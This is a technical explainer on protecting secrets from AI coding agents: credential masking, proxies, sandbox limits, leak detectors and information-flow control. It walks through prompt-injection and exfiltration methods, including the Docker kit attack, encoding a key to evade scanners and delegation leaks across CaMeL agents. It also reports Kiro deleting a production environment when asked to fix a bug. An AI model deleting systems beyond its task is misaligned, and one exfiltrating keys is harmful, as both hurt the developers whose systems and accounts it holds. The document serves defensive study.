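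NVIDIA's ranking makes sense for its main concern, an attacker taking control of the developer's machine. For protecting secrets, blocking reads should rank higher than "recommended". Blocking every tool from reading a key keeps it out of the context. Once a key is in the context, a network limit on shell commands can't stop the agent from sending it with another tool. But blocking reads outside the project doesn't protect the project's own .env file, because a sandbox leaves the project folder open so that the agent can work. That file needs a separate rule that names it and applies to the file-reading tool as well as the shell.

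## Can an agent use a credential without seeing it?

A rule that stops the agent's commands from opening .env also stops its test runs from using the keys in the file. Credential substitution avoids this by giving the agent a placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real key on permitted requests. A program can run with the placeholder if it only attaches the key to each request, as programs that call a payment service usually do.

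### Masking in Claude Code

Anthropic calls its version masking. Suppose the developer in the opening example had kept the payment key in an environment variable and masked it. A test that contacts the payment service would then go through these steps:

1. The harness starts the test in the sandbox with a placeholder in the variable. Claude Code creates a different placeholder for each session.
2. The test puts the placeholder in its request, where the key would normally go, and sends the request to the sandbox's filtering proxy.
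3. The proxy checks that the destination is on the sandbox's allowlist and that it may receive this particular credential.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real key, encrypts the request again and forwards it.
5. The service accepts the key, and its reply goes back to the test.

If a command prints all its environment variables, only the placeholder enters the context, so the model's provider never receives the key. The agent can copy the placeholder into a commit or a web address without harm, because it is useless to anyone who can't send requests through the proxy.

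Step 4 depends on TLS termination, where the command's encrypted connection ends at the proxy and the proxy opens a second one to the service. The user has to turn this on. Otherwise, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, but no secret is exposed.

Some services, such as Amazon's cloud, receive a signature computed from the key and the request's contents instead of the key itself. A signature computed from a placeholder is invalid, so Claude Code's proxy signs the request again with the real key, provided the user has masked both halves of the credential. It can't re-sign streaming uploads or links that a program signs in advance, so those requests fail.

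### Who decides where the key may go

The user can list the hosts that may receive each masked credential. Without a list, the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every host in the user's allowed domains. A developer who later allows a new host in order to install a package would then also let that host receive the credential. An injected instruction could get the agent to send the placeholder to that host, and the proxy would replace it with the real credential.

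Docker dropped a similar default from its sandboxes on 3 November 2026, and custom secrets no longer work there without destination hosts. Docker's rule is safer because if a user forgets to list the hosts, the login fails instead of more hosts being able to receive the secret.

A project's settings can't turn on masking. Masking lets the proxy send a real credential to a server, so Claude Code accepts it only from the user's personal settings, an administrator's settings or a startup option. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a project whose settings masked the user's GitHub token and listed the attacker's server as a permitted recipient. A project can still add rules that block credentials, since those only reduce access.

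### What masking misses

Claude Code masks files differently on Linux and macOS. On Linux, a sandboxed command that opens a masked file gets a copy with a placeholder in it. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead, so a tool that logs in with that file doesn't work inside the sandbox.

Many credential files also contain ordinary settings that a tool needs to read. For these files, the user can write a pattern that marks the secret part. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default skips the masking and leaves the real file readable. Anthropic says this default suits credentials that may legitimately be absent, and advises users to choose blocking if the pattern might miss a secret that is there. The default seems risky for a security setting, because an update to a tool could change its file format so that the pattern no longer matches. Mac users normally avoid this problem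 because Claude Code blocks the file before it tries the pattern.

Masking also covers only sandboxed shell commands. Claude Code's file-reading tool still returns the real contents of a masked file, and a command that the harness reruns outside the sandbox gets the real values. A permission rule can block the tool from reading the file, but the rule also applies to shell commands, so it could keep them from reading the placeholder copy. An environment variable is easier to mask, as long as its value isn't also in a file the agent can open.

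Some tools that use valuable credentials don't work well in the sandbox. Most database clients, for example, have to run outside it with the real password. On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google's cloud may fail to verify encrypted connections inside the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running them outside it as one possible fix.

### Other ways to withhold a key

Three other designs keep the original credential away from the agent. They differ in what the agent can read and whether it can still use the account.

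| Design | What the agent can read | Can the agent use the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking in Claude Code | A placeholder | Yes, at permitted hosts |
| Removal before the agent starts, in Codex cloud | Nothing, unless the setup left a copy | No |
| Session token in Claude Cowork | Possibly the token, but not the original credentials | Yes, while the token is valid |
| Local proxy that adds the key | Nothing | Yes, through the proxy |

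Codex cloud runs the agent in containers that OpenAI manages. Each task has a setup phase, which can use the network to install software, followed by an agent phase, which is offline by default. Secrets the user configures are available during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. This works for a key used to download private packages, but the agent can't test code that needs a key at runtime. A setup script could also expose a key by writing it to a file that the agent later reads.

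Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords, and gives the virtual machine a revocable session token. Unlike a placeholder, the token is a real credential, so a thief might be able to use it until somebody revokes it. But stealing it doesn't give the thief the credentials in the keychain.

A user can also run a small proxy on their own computer, outside the sandbox, and have the program call the proxy instead of the service. The proxy adds the authentication header, which contains the key, and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. It doesn't have to decrypt anything, because the program sends the request directly to the proxy. However, any program that can reach the proxy can use the account. This is a particular problem with Claude Code on macOS, where the setting that lets sandboxed commands connect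 directly to such a proxy also lets them connect to every other service on the machine.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similar proxy for developers who run agents in their own environments. It also warns that keeping a key in a secrets manager, a protected store for credentials, isn't enough if the developer then loads the key into the agent's environment, where code written by the agent can read it.

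### The flaw in Docker Sandboxes

Substitution makes the destination check critical, because the proxy will send the real key wherever the check permits. Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine and keeps the keys outside. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a flaw in this arrangement that its researcher Peyton Kennedy discovered. It involves kits, which are packaged agent configurations that other people can write. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains what went wrong with the check, and the attack would have worked as follows:

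1. A developer approves a kit's use of a key, for example one for Anthropic's service. Docker records which domains may receive it.
2. An attacker publishes an update to the kit that changes the destination to a server they control.
3. On the next run, Docker checks that the developer has approved the service, but not that the destination is one of the recorded domains.
4. The proxy inserts the real key and sends it to the attacker without prompting the developer.

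The attacker didn't have to escape from the virtual machine, so a stronger virtual machine wouldn't have helped. The developer's approval was also sensible at the time, because the kit changed afterwards.

PCQuest lists 13 affected services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google, which all relied on the same code. The flaw was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released the day Endor Labs published its findings. Endor Labs rated its severity 8.2 out of 10 (Faisal, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*). The new version enforces the approved destinations and treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing.

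The demonstration used a test credential, and PCQuest notes that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. However, SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the security logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key to a request, so a theft would have looked like ordinary permitted traffic. The article repeats advice to replace keys if there are signs of suspicious activity. Since the logs might not show any, developers who ran third-party kits on an affected version have good reason to replace their keys anyway.

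Claude Code's masking is less exposed to this kind of attack because a project can't change the settings that list the permitted recipients. Endor Labs sells software for checking third-party code, so it benefits from attention to such flaws, but Docker's fix supports Endor's account.

### Misusing an account without its key

An agent that can't read a key may still be able to do harm with it. For example, Docker Sandboxes gives code in the sandbox access to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds a developer's login keys and uses them on request. This lets the AI agent do work such as pushing commits. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, which summarises an article by Docker, points out that malicious code in the sandbox can't take the key but can use the SSH agent to log in while the sandbox is running. Docker limits this by allowing SSH connections only where a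 rule names the address and port. But pushing commits requires a rule that allows the server hosting the developer's code, and the developer's account there is the one most worth misusing.

A masked GitHub token has the same weakness. A command that can't reveal the token can still use it to post a customer list in a public comment. The proxy would allow the request because it sends a permitted credential to a permitted host. Substitution also doesn't stop a request that carries the attacker's own key, as in the Cowork file leak.

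If a proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, an agent that writes the placeholder in a public comment would publish the real key. The proxy can avoid this by replacing the placeholder only in the authentication header, but some services expect the key elsewhere in the request.

An agent can also misuse an account when no attacker is involved. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Kiro had an operator's permissions and chose to delete the whole production environment and rebuild it. Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours in a Chinese region, according to @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026), again summarising Docker. Hiding the credential from Kiro would not have prevented the deletion, which required only permission to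 use the account. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review changes that AI makes to production systems.

### Secrets in replies and in the work itself

Masking replaces credentials in outgoing requests, but a reply can bring new secrets into the agent's context. If an agent asks a cloud service for a program's settings, the reply may list the program's passwords. Some services create new keys on request and return them in full. A service that repeats the request in an error message could return the key the proxy had just inserted.

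@IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策* reports that attackers in the 2025 Nx attack used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, exposing further secrets that had never been on the victims' computers. Those attackers had the tokens themselves, but an agent with a masked token and the same permissions could read the same repositories, and any secrets in them would enter its context.

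Substitution can't protect information that the model needs to understand. A program can pass on a key without knowing its value, but an agent can't repair a function it can't read or answer a customer's complaint without seeing the message. Users can sometimes replace names and account numbers with invented ones, but this doesn't work when the agent needs the actual figures, such as to find out why a customer's bill is wrong. Source code, messages and customer records often have to enter the context, so the user has to rely on limits on where the agent can send them.

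### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The permissions on an agent's credential limit how much harm it can do in an account. A GitHub token that can only read one repository can't publish a comment or expose other repositories, whether the agent misuses it or a thief steals it. OpenAI applies this idea to the key that an agent's environment uses to connect to OpenAI's service. Code written by the agent can read this key, but the key only authorises connecting environments. The application's more powerful key stays outside the environment.

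A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. If a thief is equally likely to steal a key at any point in its life, a 90-day key has an average of 45 days left when it is stolen, and a one-hour key has 30 minutes. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* reports, citing the security firm CloudSEK, that in November 2026 one attacker took more than 50,000 credentials from at least 19,000 machines in ten days by exploiting a flaw in web software. The attacker ranked the credentials by estimated value, then tested keys for AI services to find out which still worked and what they permitted. Repairing the servers didn't end the danger, because stolen credentials work until they expire or somebody revokes them.

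These thefts didn't involve coding agents, but a thief could sort keys leaked by an agent in the same way. Many one-hour keys would probably have expired before the attacker tested them. Expiry is less useful against an attack that uses each key immediately, and it wouldn't have stopped Kiro, which did its damage while still authorised to use the account. Narrow permissions help in both of these cases.

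Giving the agent its own key for each project further limits the damage from a theft. PCQuest notes that a stolen key does more damage if the developer has reused it across projects. Developers may also hesitate to revoke a key that several programs depend on, but they can revoke one that only the agent uses without interrupting anything else.

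## Can software track or detect a secret once the model has read it?

When a secret has to enter the model's context, software can still try to stop it from leaving, either by searching outgoing data for it or by tracking which data influenced each tool call. An agent can easily encode the secret or otherwise change its form, which defeats many searches. Tracking relies on where the data came from, which encoding doesn't change.

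### Scanners

A pattern scanner searches text for known credential formats, such as the fixed letters at the start of a provider's keys. It doesn't need a list of the user's secrets, but it misses secrets with no recognisable format. For example, the scanners that Apiiro tried missed passwords in commands.

Exact matching compares outgoing text with a list of the user's actual secrets, so it works for secrets of any format. It would probably have caught the key in the opening example, because the model copied it into the address unchanged. But it fails if the text changes. For example, the password "tulip-482" becomes "dHVsaXAtNDgy" in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits. Exact matching would also miss the password if an agent sent "tulip" in one request and "-482" in the next.

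A scanner can decode Base64 before it checks for the secret, but the agent could reverse the text or use a code that an attacker invented. The scanner could also search for fragments, but "tulip" and "482" both appear in plenty of harmless text. Even an accidental leak can change a secret. Programs often write a slash in a web address as "%2F", so a key containing a slash may no longer match.

A scanner can also miss a secret because of where it runs. A harness can scan the arguments of a tool call before running it, but if a command uploads a file, its arguments contain the file's name and not the secret inside. To find that secret, a scanner would have to read the file or the decrypted network traffic.

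### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake key that no legitimate task requires. If one appears in outgoing data, something has probably gone wrong, so decoys cause few false alarms.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for the chance that an attacker takes a decoy instead of a real credential. If the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance is *k*/(*m* + *k*). With two real keys and eight decoys, this is 80%. The chance of detection is slightly lower because the scanner may miss a stolen decoy.

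The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell which keys are real. In a settings file, the name beside a key usually indicates its purpose, so an attacker can use an injected instruction to request the payment key specifically. Decoys are even less useful against accidental leaks, since an agent that is trying to make a payment test work will use the key that works. Credential substitution could help because the agent sees only a placeholder, and software could raise an alarm whenever that placeholder is about to be sent to an unapproved host.

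### Reading the model's activations

Chauhan and Revankar combined decoys with two other detectors. One examines the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. This detector therefore doesn't depend on how the model later writes the secret.

The detector works in three steps:

1. It takes the activations from the last quarter of the model's layers, at the end of the prompt and just before the model starts its answer. Activations at the credential itself would be no use, because they can't reflect any text that comes after it.
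2. For each layer, it measures how far these activations are from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts.
3. A small neural network, trained on harmless prompts and attempts to extract credentials, turns these distances into a decision. If it raises an alarm, the system can stop the model before it writes anything.

The other detector estimates how much information about the secret each reply reveals and adds up the estimates over the conversation. It is meant to catch an attacker who extracts a key one character at a time.

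The white-box tests used four small open models: Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the single-prompt tests, Chauhan and Revankar took attacks from four public collections and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Filter on the model's output | 55% | 8% |
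| Search for decoys in the output | 30% | 0% |
| Combined system without activations | 71% | 0.8% |
| Activation detector alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full combined system | 94% | 1.8% |

A false alarm rate of 1.8% is still a problem if attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 18 of every 19 alarms would be false.

In a separate test of 50 invented conversations, the running total detected 90% of slow leaks, while a search for exact strings detected none. The running-total detector adds at most about 4.1 bits per reply and blocks at 10 bits, so it cannot block before the third reply. It missed conversations in which the attacker extracted something early and then stopped. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new session.

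None of these results covers the leak in the opening example. Chauhan and Revankar exclude credentials passed in structured tool-call arguments, which they call "a severe structural blind spot". A key in a web-fetch address is one such credential. They recommend applying the decoy search and the running total to arguments before the harness runs the call. That seems feasible, but the detection rates may not be the same. Agents put real credentials in arguments for good reasons, such as logging in, so a detector would have to distinguish proper use from theft.

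The activation detector also needs access to the model's activations, which the provider of a hosted model has but a developer using it doesn't. And because the detector was trained on attacks, it may miss accidental leaks, where the model reveals the key without being asked for it.

### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control tracks data instead of recognising it. Each value carries a label, labels combine when values are combined, and the harness refuses a call if the label on its data doesn't permit the destination. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two-part labels that list who may read a value and record whether it came from a trusted source.

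Suppose Ana asks an agent to read her private budget, look up an exchange rate on a web page and message the converted total to her accountant, Ben.

| Value | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget file | Ana and Ben | Yes |
| Web page | Anyone | No |
| Message made from both | Ana and Ben | No |

The message gets the stricter of each pair of labels. Only people who may read both sources may read it, and it is untrusted because one of the sources is untrusted. If the web page contains an injected instruction to send the budget to a stranger, the harness finds that the stranger isn't on the list of readers and refuses to send it. Encoding the budget wouldn't get around this check, since the encoded text would carry the same label.

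This reader rule doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage. A separate rule can require actions with consequences to depend only on trusted data. That would stop the web page from triggering any message, including an embarrassing one to Ben.

### Why labelling the whole context blocks too much

The harness can't tell which values a language model used to write the message, although the example assumes it can. Any part of the context may have influenced any word of the output, so the safe assumption is that all of it did, and each new tool call gets the combined label of everything in the context.

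For a coding agent, this would soon forbid nearly everything. Once the agent has opened a .env file that only the developer may read, a search query gets the file's label and can't go to the search company, and a commit can't go to GitHub. Once the agent has also read a web page, every later call is untrusted. The label can't loosen during the session, because the harness keeps sending the same text back to the model.

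Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack, with planted prompt injections. When rules were enforced on whole-context labels, the share of tasks an ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed fell from 93.3% to 20% in Slack and from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking. Travel tasks were unaffected, because the rules let many travel tools run on untrusted data.

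One remedy is to work out which parts of the context influenced an answer, then have the model write the answer again from those parts alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label. CaMeL and FIDES instead keep values that would make the label more restrictive out of the context.

### How CaMeL and FIDES hide values from the planning model

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide an agent into two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain. With Ana's request, it would work like this:

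1. The planning model sees Ana's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the budget or the web page. It writes a short program that reads the file, fetches the page, extracts the exchange rate, calculates the total and sends it to Ben.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs this plan and keeps each result in a variable that the planning model can't read.
3. When the plan needs something from the web page, a second model reads the page and returns the rate. This quarantined model has no tools.
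4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the arguments came from and whether they may go to that destination.

An injected instruction on the web page could still make the quarantined model return the wrong rate. It couldn't add a recipient, because the planning model had written the plan before anything read the page.

In Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed, the planning model chooses one call at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. It sees a result only if that result wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive. FIDES stores the other results in variables, which the model can pass to tools by name without seeing their contents.

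An agent's next step sometimes depends on a hidden value. If a user asks for a calendar entry only if an email requests a meeting, FIDES can have a quarantined model read the email and answer yes or no. The planning model sees only that answer, which is too short to hold an injected instruction, so a rule can treat it more leniently than free text. But an agent that could ask unlimited yes-or-no questions about a key could reconstruct it, so such a rule should also limit the number of questions.

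FIDES also doesn't guarantee that information won't leak through the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, but it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had used private data. They settled for controlling the data that passes directly into a call.

### How well they work

In the 2025 FIDES test, 152 of the attacks succeeded without defences. With FIDES's rules enforced, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real violation.

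The zero shows that the rules hold when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack hidden in it. A real deployment has no list of attacks to work from, and the test doesn't show that people would label everything correctly without one. The test also hid only untrusted values from the planning model. Private values stayed visible to it, and the rules on where data could be sent had to protect them.

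The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed with no attack present.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Whole-context labels, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the performance that whole-context labels had lost, except in travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a prompt injection works.

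Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted copy of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the copy completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. Because a competitor adapted it, the copy may understate CaMeL's performance. CaMeL's planning model has to know the format of each tool's output before seeing any, so CaMeL performs poorly when tool descriptions are incomplete.

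Peters-Gill and colleagues supplied those descriptions and tested newer models. On 112 industrial tasks for groups of cooperating agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The drop seems to be smaller with better models, though it doesn't disappear.

They also found that when one CaMeL agent delegates work to another, the first can copy a hidden value into its written instructions, and the second treats those instructions as coming from its user. In one demonstration, a note planted in a database passed through two agents and then led a third to email job applicants' details to an outsider. In an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, and all the remaining successful attacks used this route. Sending the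 data separately from the instructions reduced the rate to zero.

Those tests ran without CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so they measured whether injected text could change the plan, not whether private data could leave through a planned call. The benchmark is also getting too easy, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model.

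### Would this suit a coding agent?

AgentDojo doesn't test software development, which is harder to plan in advance. An agent fixing a program runs it, reads the error and decides what to do next, so it can't do much if it isn't allowed to see the error message.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too (2026)* adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planning model has to prepare for whatever might appear. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. A long debugging session might need even more.

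Shell commands also make labelling difficult. Under Costa and colleagues' rules, a tool's output gets the combined label of everything the tool may read, so output from a command that can read almost the whole computer would get the strictest label. A sandbox could help by blocking the command from private folders, so that their labels no longer apply. The tracker would still have to treat the project's .env file as private if the command could open it.

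Existing methods also slow agents down substantially, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). The paper describes systems that ask a model to judge how information has flowed, but the model can be wrong, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.

### Newer systems and deployment

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES as part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers can now have the framework check labels before a sensitive tool runs. In its documentation, Microsoft still calls the feature experimental and recommends using it alongside other precautions.

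*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two systems that extend the method: NeuroTaint, which tracks influence through both the model and ordinary program code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the arguments of sensitive calls.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that combines tracking with detection. FlowSeal labels private records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data, whether or not the assistant has detected a privacy problem. When the labels alone aren't enough to decide whether to allow a call, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output. This model doesn't see the conversation, so an attacker has less opportunity to mislead it.

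In one of the team's attacks, the attacker asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document, which looks like teamwork rather than a request for private data. This attack leaked 52.2% of the targeted items under an earlier defence and 0.5% under FlowSeal. In another, the attacker asks the assistant to delete the false entries from a mix of real and invented records, leaving only the real ones. With live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal.

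FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative. These are good results for an assistant dealing with people who pry for private information. The tests excluded prompt injection and malicious tools, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has started following an attacker's instructions.

### Checking addresses against a public index

OpenAI's defence against leaks through web addresses, which the opening example mentioned, needs no labels. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, the system checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, ChatGPT can load the page. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try something else or warns the user that the address may contain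 information from the conversation.

This check stops addresses built from private data because the crawler couldn't have found them. If the model writes an address ending in the developer's payment key, the crawler won't have found that address before unless somebody had already published the key. The check doesn't have to recognise the key, so it also stops addresses that contain the key in encoded form.

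A list of trusted sites doesn't give the same protection. OpenAI points out that many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to a site that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it.

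An agent can still leak information through its choice of known pages, as with the fixed list of 1,024 pages described earlier. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, confirms that OpenAI acknowledges this gap. The post suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would make it harder to spell out a key with repeated visits, though some information could still leak.

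According to the post, even a good check protects only the products that use it. OpenAI introduced an earlier version of its check in December 2023, but its Mac and iPhone apps did not have it at first.

The index works well for an agent that reads published pages, but less well for a coding agent's other requests. A call to a payment service or a search of a private code repository often uses an address that no crawler has seen. The harness would have to ask the user about many of these requests or exempt the services the project depends on.

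## How much safer does a lightweight sandbox make a supervised agent?

When McCanna published his bubblewrap configuration in January 2026, other developers disagreed about whether a supervised agent needs a sandbox. One saw only two sensible ways to work. Either the agent has full access to the machine and a person checks every tool call, or it has full control of a virtual machine in the cloud and the person comes back when it has finished. This developer thought a lightweight sandbox combined the drawbacks of both, because the agent can do less and still needs watching. But they conceded that it might help when a supervisor approves a call that looks safe but leaks a secret from the context.

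Another developer thought that preventing such leaks was the main reason to have a sandbox. They argued that the most likely disaster is the agent leaking the user's keys, either by accident or because of an injected instruction, and that a simple sandbox stops both kinds of leak. They thought an agent was less likely to work patiently at breaking out of a weak sandbox, so a virtual machine might not be worth the trouble. A critic replied that containing an agent under an attacker's control would take at least a virtual machine.

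A third developer worried that partial protections make the risk feel smaller than it is. In this developer's view, developers add them instead of no longer letting language models run commands on their computers.

The argument about virtual machines is confused, because a boundary that is hard to break can still let data through. A virtual machine is harder to break, but in the Cowork case the files left one through a permitted service. Working in the cloud protects the keys in a developer's home folder mainly because those keys aren't on the cloud machine. The project's code and any key the task needs are on it, and only its network rules limit where they can go.

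Anthropic argues for firm limits because the damage an agent could do grows with its access, even as better training makes failures rarer. Training, classifiers and human approval reduce the chance of a bad action, but each sometimes misses one. A limit on what the agent can reach doesn't depend on anyone recognising the action as bad. Anthropic also counts it as a benefit that a tight boundary lets people relax their supervision, which the developer worried about reassurance would consider a danger. Who is right depends on whether the boundary covers the route the secret takes.

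### Five leaks under three arrangements

The table applies to Claude Code in Manual mode with default file access and no saved approvals. An allowed host is one on the sandbox's allowlist.

| Leak | Approvals only | Sandbox, approvals kept | Sandbox with auto-allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the project's .env file by accident | No prompt; the key goes to the model's provider | The same, unless the user has blocked the file | The same, unless the user has blocked the file |
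| A shell command sends the key to an unknown host | One prompt, showing the command | Two prompts, showing the command and then the host | One prompt, showing only the host |
| A shell command sends the key to an allowed host | One prompt, showing the command | One prompt, showing the command | No prompt; the key goes out |
| The web-fetching tool or an MCP tool sends the key | A prompt, unless a rule permits the call | The same | The same |
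| A deceived user pastes in instructions that make a shell command send the key | A prompt for a command that matches the instructions | The same, plus a prompt for the host if it is new | A prompt for the host if it is new, otherwise none |

With default settings, the sandbox adds protection beyond approvals only when a shell command tries to reach a new host. It doesn't prevent an accidental read of a secret, because sandboxed commands can still read the project's files.

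The web and MCP row is the same in all three columns because those tools run outside the sandbox, as Anthropic documents. For a shell command to an allowed host, auto-allow is worse than no sandbox because it removes the only check.

The last row includes Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt. The sandbox would block that theft without the user's help only if the settings hid the credentials file from every tool or refused new hosts outright.

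An injected instruction can still send a secret out of a sandbox by using an allowed host or a tool the sandbox doesn't cover. Anthropic's October 2025 announcement therefore went too far in claiming that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated".

### An invented calculation

How much these differences matter depends on how often each kind of leak occurs. In an example with invented numbers, an agent makes 100 attempts to send a secret to someone who shouldn't have it, whether by mistake or because of an injection. In 60 attempts a shell command contacts a host that the sandbox blocks, in 10 it contacts an allowed host, and in 30 the agent uses a tool that the sandbox doesn't cover. The supervisor catches 10% of the attempts that appear in a prompt.

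| Route | Attempts | Leaks with approvals only | Leaks with sandbox, approvals kept | Leaks with sandbox and auto-allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked host | 60 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Allowed host | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Uncovered tool | 30 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 36 | 37 |

Let *b*, *a* and *u* be the shares of attempts that use a blocked host, an allowed host and an uncovered tool, and let *c* be the share that the supervisor catches. The share of attempts that succeed is then:

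- 1 − *c* with approvals only
- (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) with the sandbox and approvals
- *a* + *u*(1 − *c*) with the sandbox and auto-allow

The two sandbox settings differ by *a* × *c*, which here is 10% of 10%, or one attempt in 100. The difference is small because auto-allow removes only the supervisor's check on commands to allowed hosts, and this supervisor rarely catches anything.

Other assumptions give very different results. Each row below changes one thing and keeps the rest of the example.

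| Change to the example | Approvals only | Sandbox, approvals kept | Sandbox with auto-allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 36% | 37% |
| Every attempt uses an allowed host | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Every attempt uses an uncovered tool | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The supervisor catches 50% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| The supervisor catches 90% | 10% | 4% | 13% |
| Half of the blocked hosts become allowed | 90% | 63% | 67% |
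| The harness asks about new hosts instead of blocking them | 90% | 85% | 91% |

The developer who prefers full supervision to auto-allow has a reasonable case only if the supervisor is very attentive. In this example, approvals alone are safer than auto-allow once the supervisor catches more than about 86% of attempts. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers refused only about 76% of harmful requests even with the most informative prompts, and a developer with routine work to finish would probably do worse.

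The case against using a sandbox while keeping approvals is much weaker, because the combination never lets through more leaks than approvals alone, as long as the supervisor stays equally attentive.

Supervisors may pay less attention when an agent is sandboxed. Most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they were more likely to approve requests from an agent in an isolated environment. This hardly matters for the inattentive supervisor in the example. Even if they caught nothing, leaks would rise only from 36% to 40%, still far below the 90% without a sandbox. But if a supervisor who catches 90% of leaks without the sandbox relaxed and caught fewer than 75% with it, more secrets would leak than before.

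People who feel safer with a sandbox might also use agents more, or keep more valuable keys where agents can reach them. If 36% of attempts succeed instead of 90%, two and a half times as many attempts would produce the same number of leaks.

### Approving new hosts

In the main example, the sandbox blocks 60 attempts outright. Claude Code's sandbox normally prompts the user to approve a new host instead, so those 60 attempts would fail only if the user refused.

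Suppose the supervisor also catches 10% of attempts at the host prompt. With approvals kept, each of the 60 attempts has to pass two prompts, and 81% (0.9 × 0.9) do. About 85 of all 100 attempts succeed. With auto-allow there is only one prompt, and 91 succeed, slightly more than with no sandbox. In this case the sandbox reduces leaks only slightly or not at all, even though the software is working correctly.

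Auto-allow is better than approvals alone if the user refuses at least 12% of the leaks at the host prompt. That seems achievable because a short, unfamiliar host name is easier to judge than a long command, though the name in the opening example looked reasonable. A request to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox also gives a tired user another chance to approve it.

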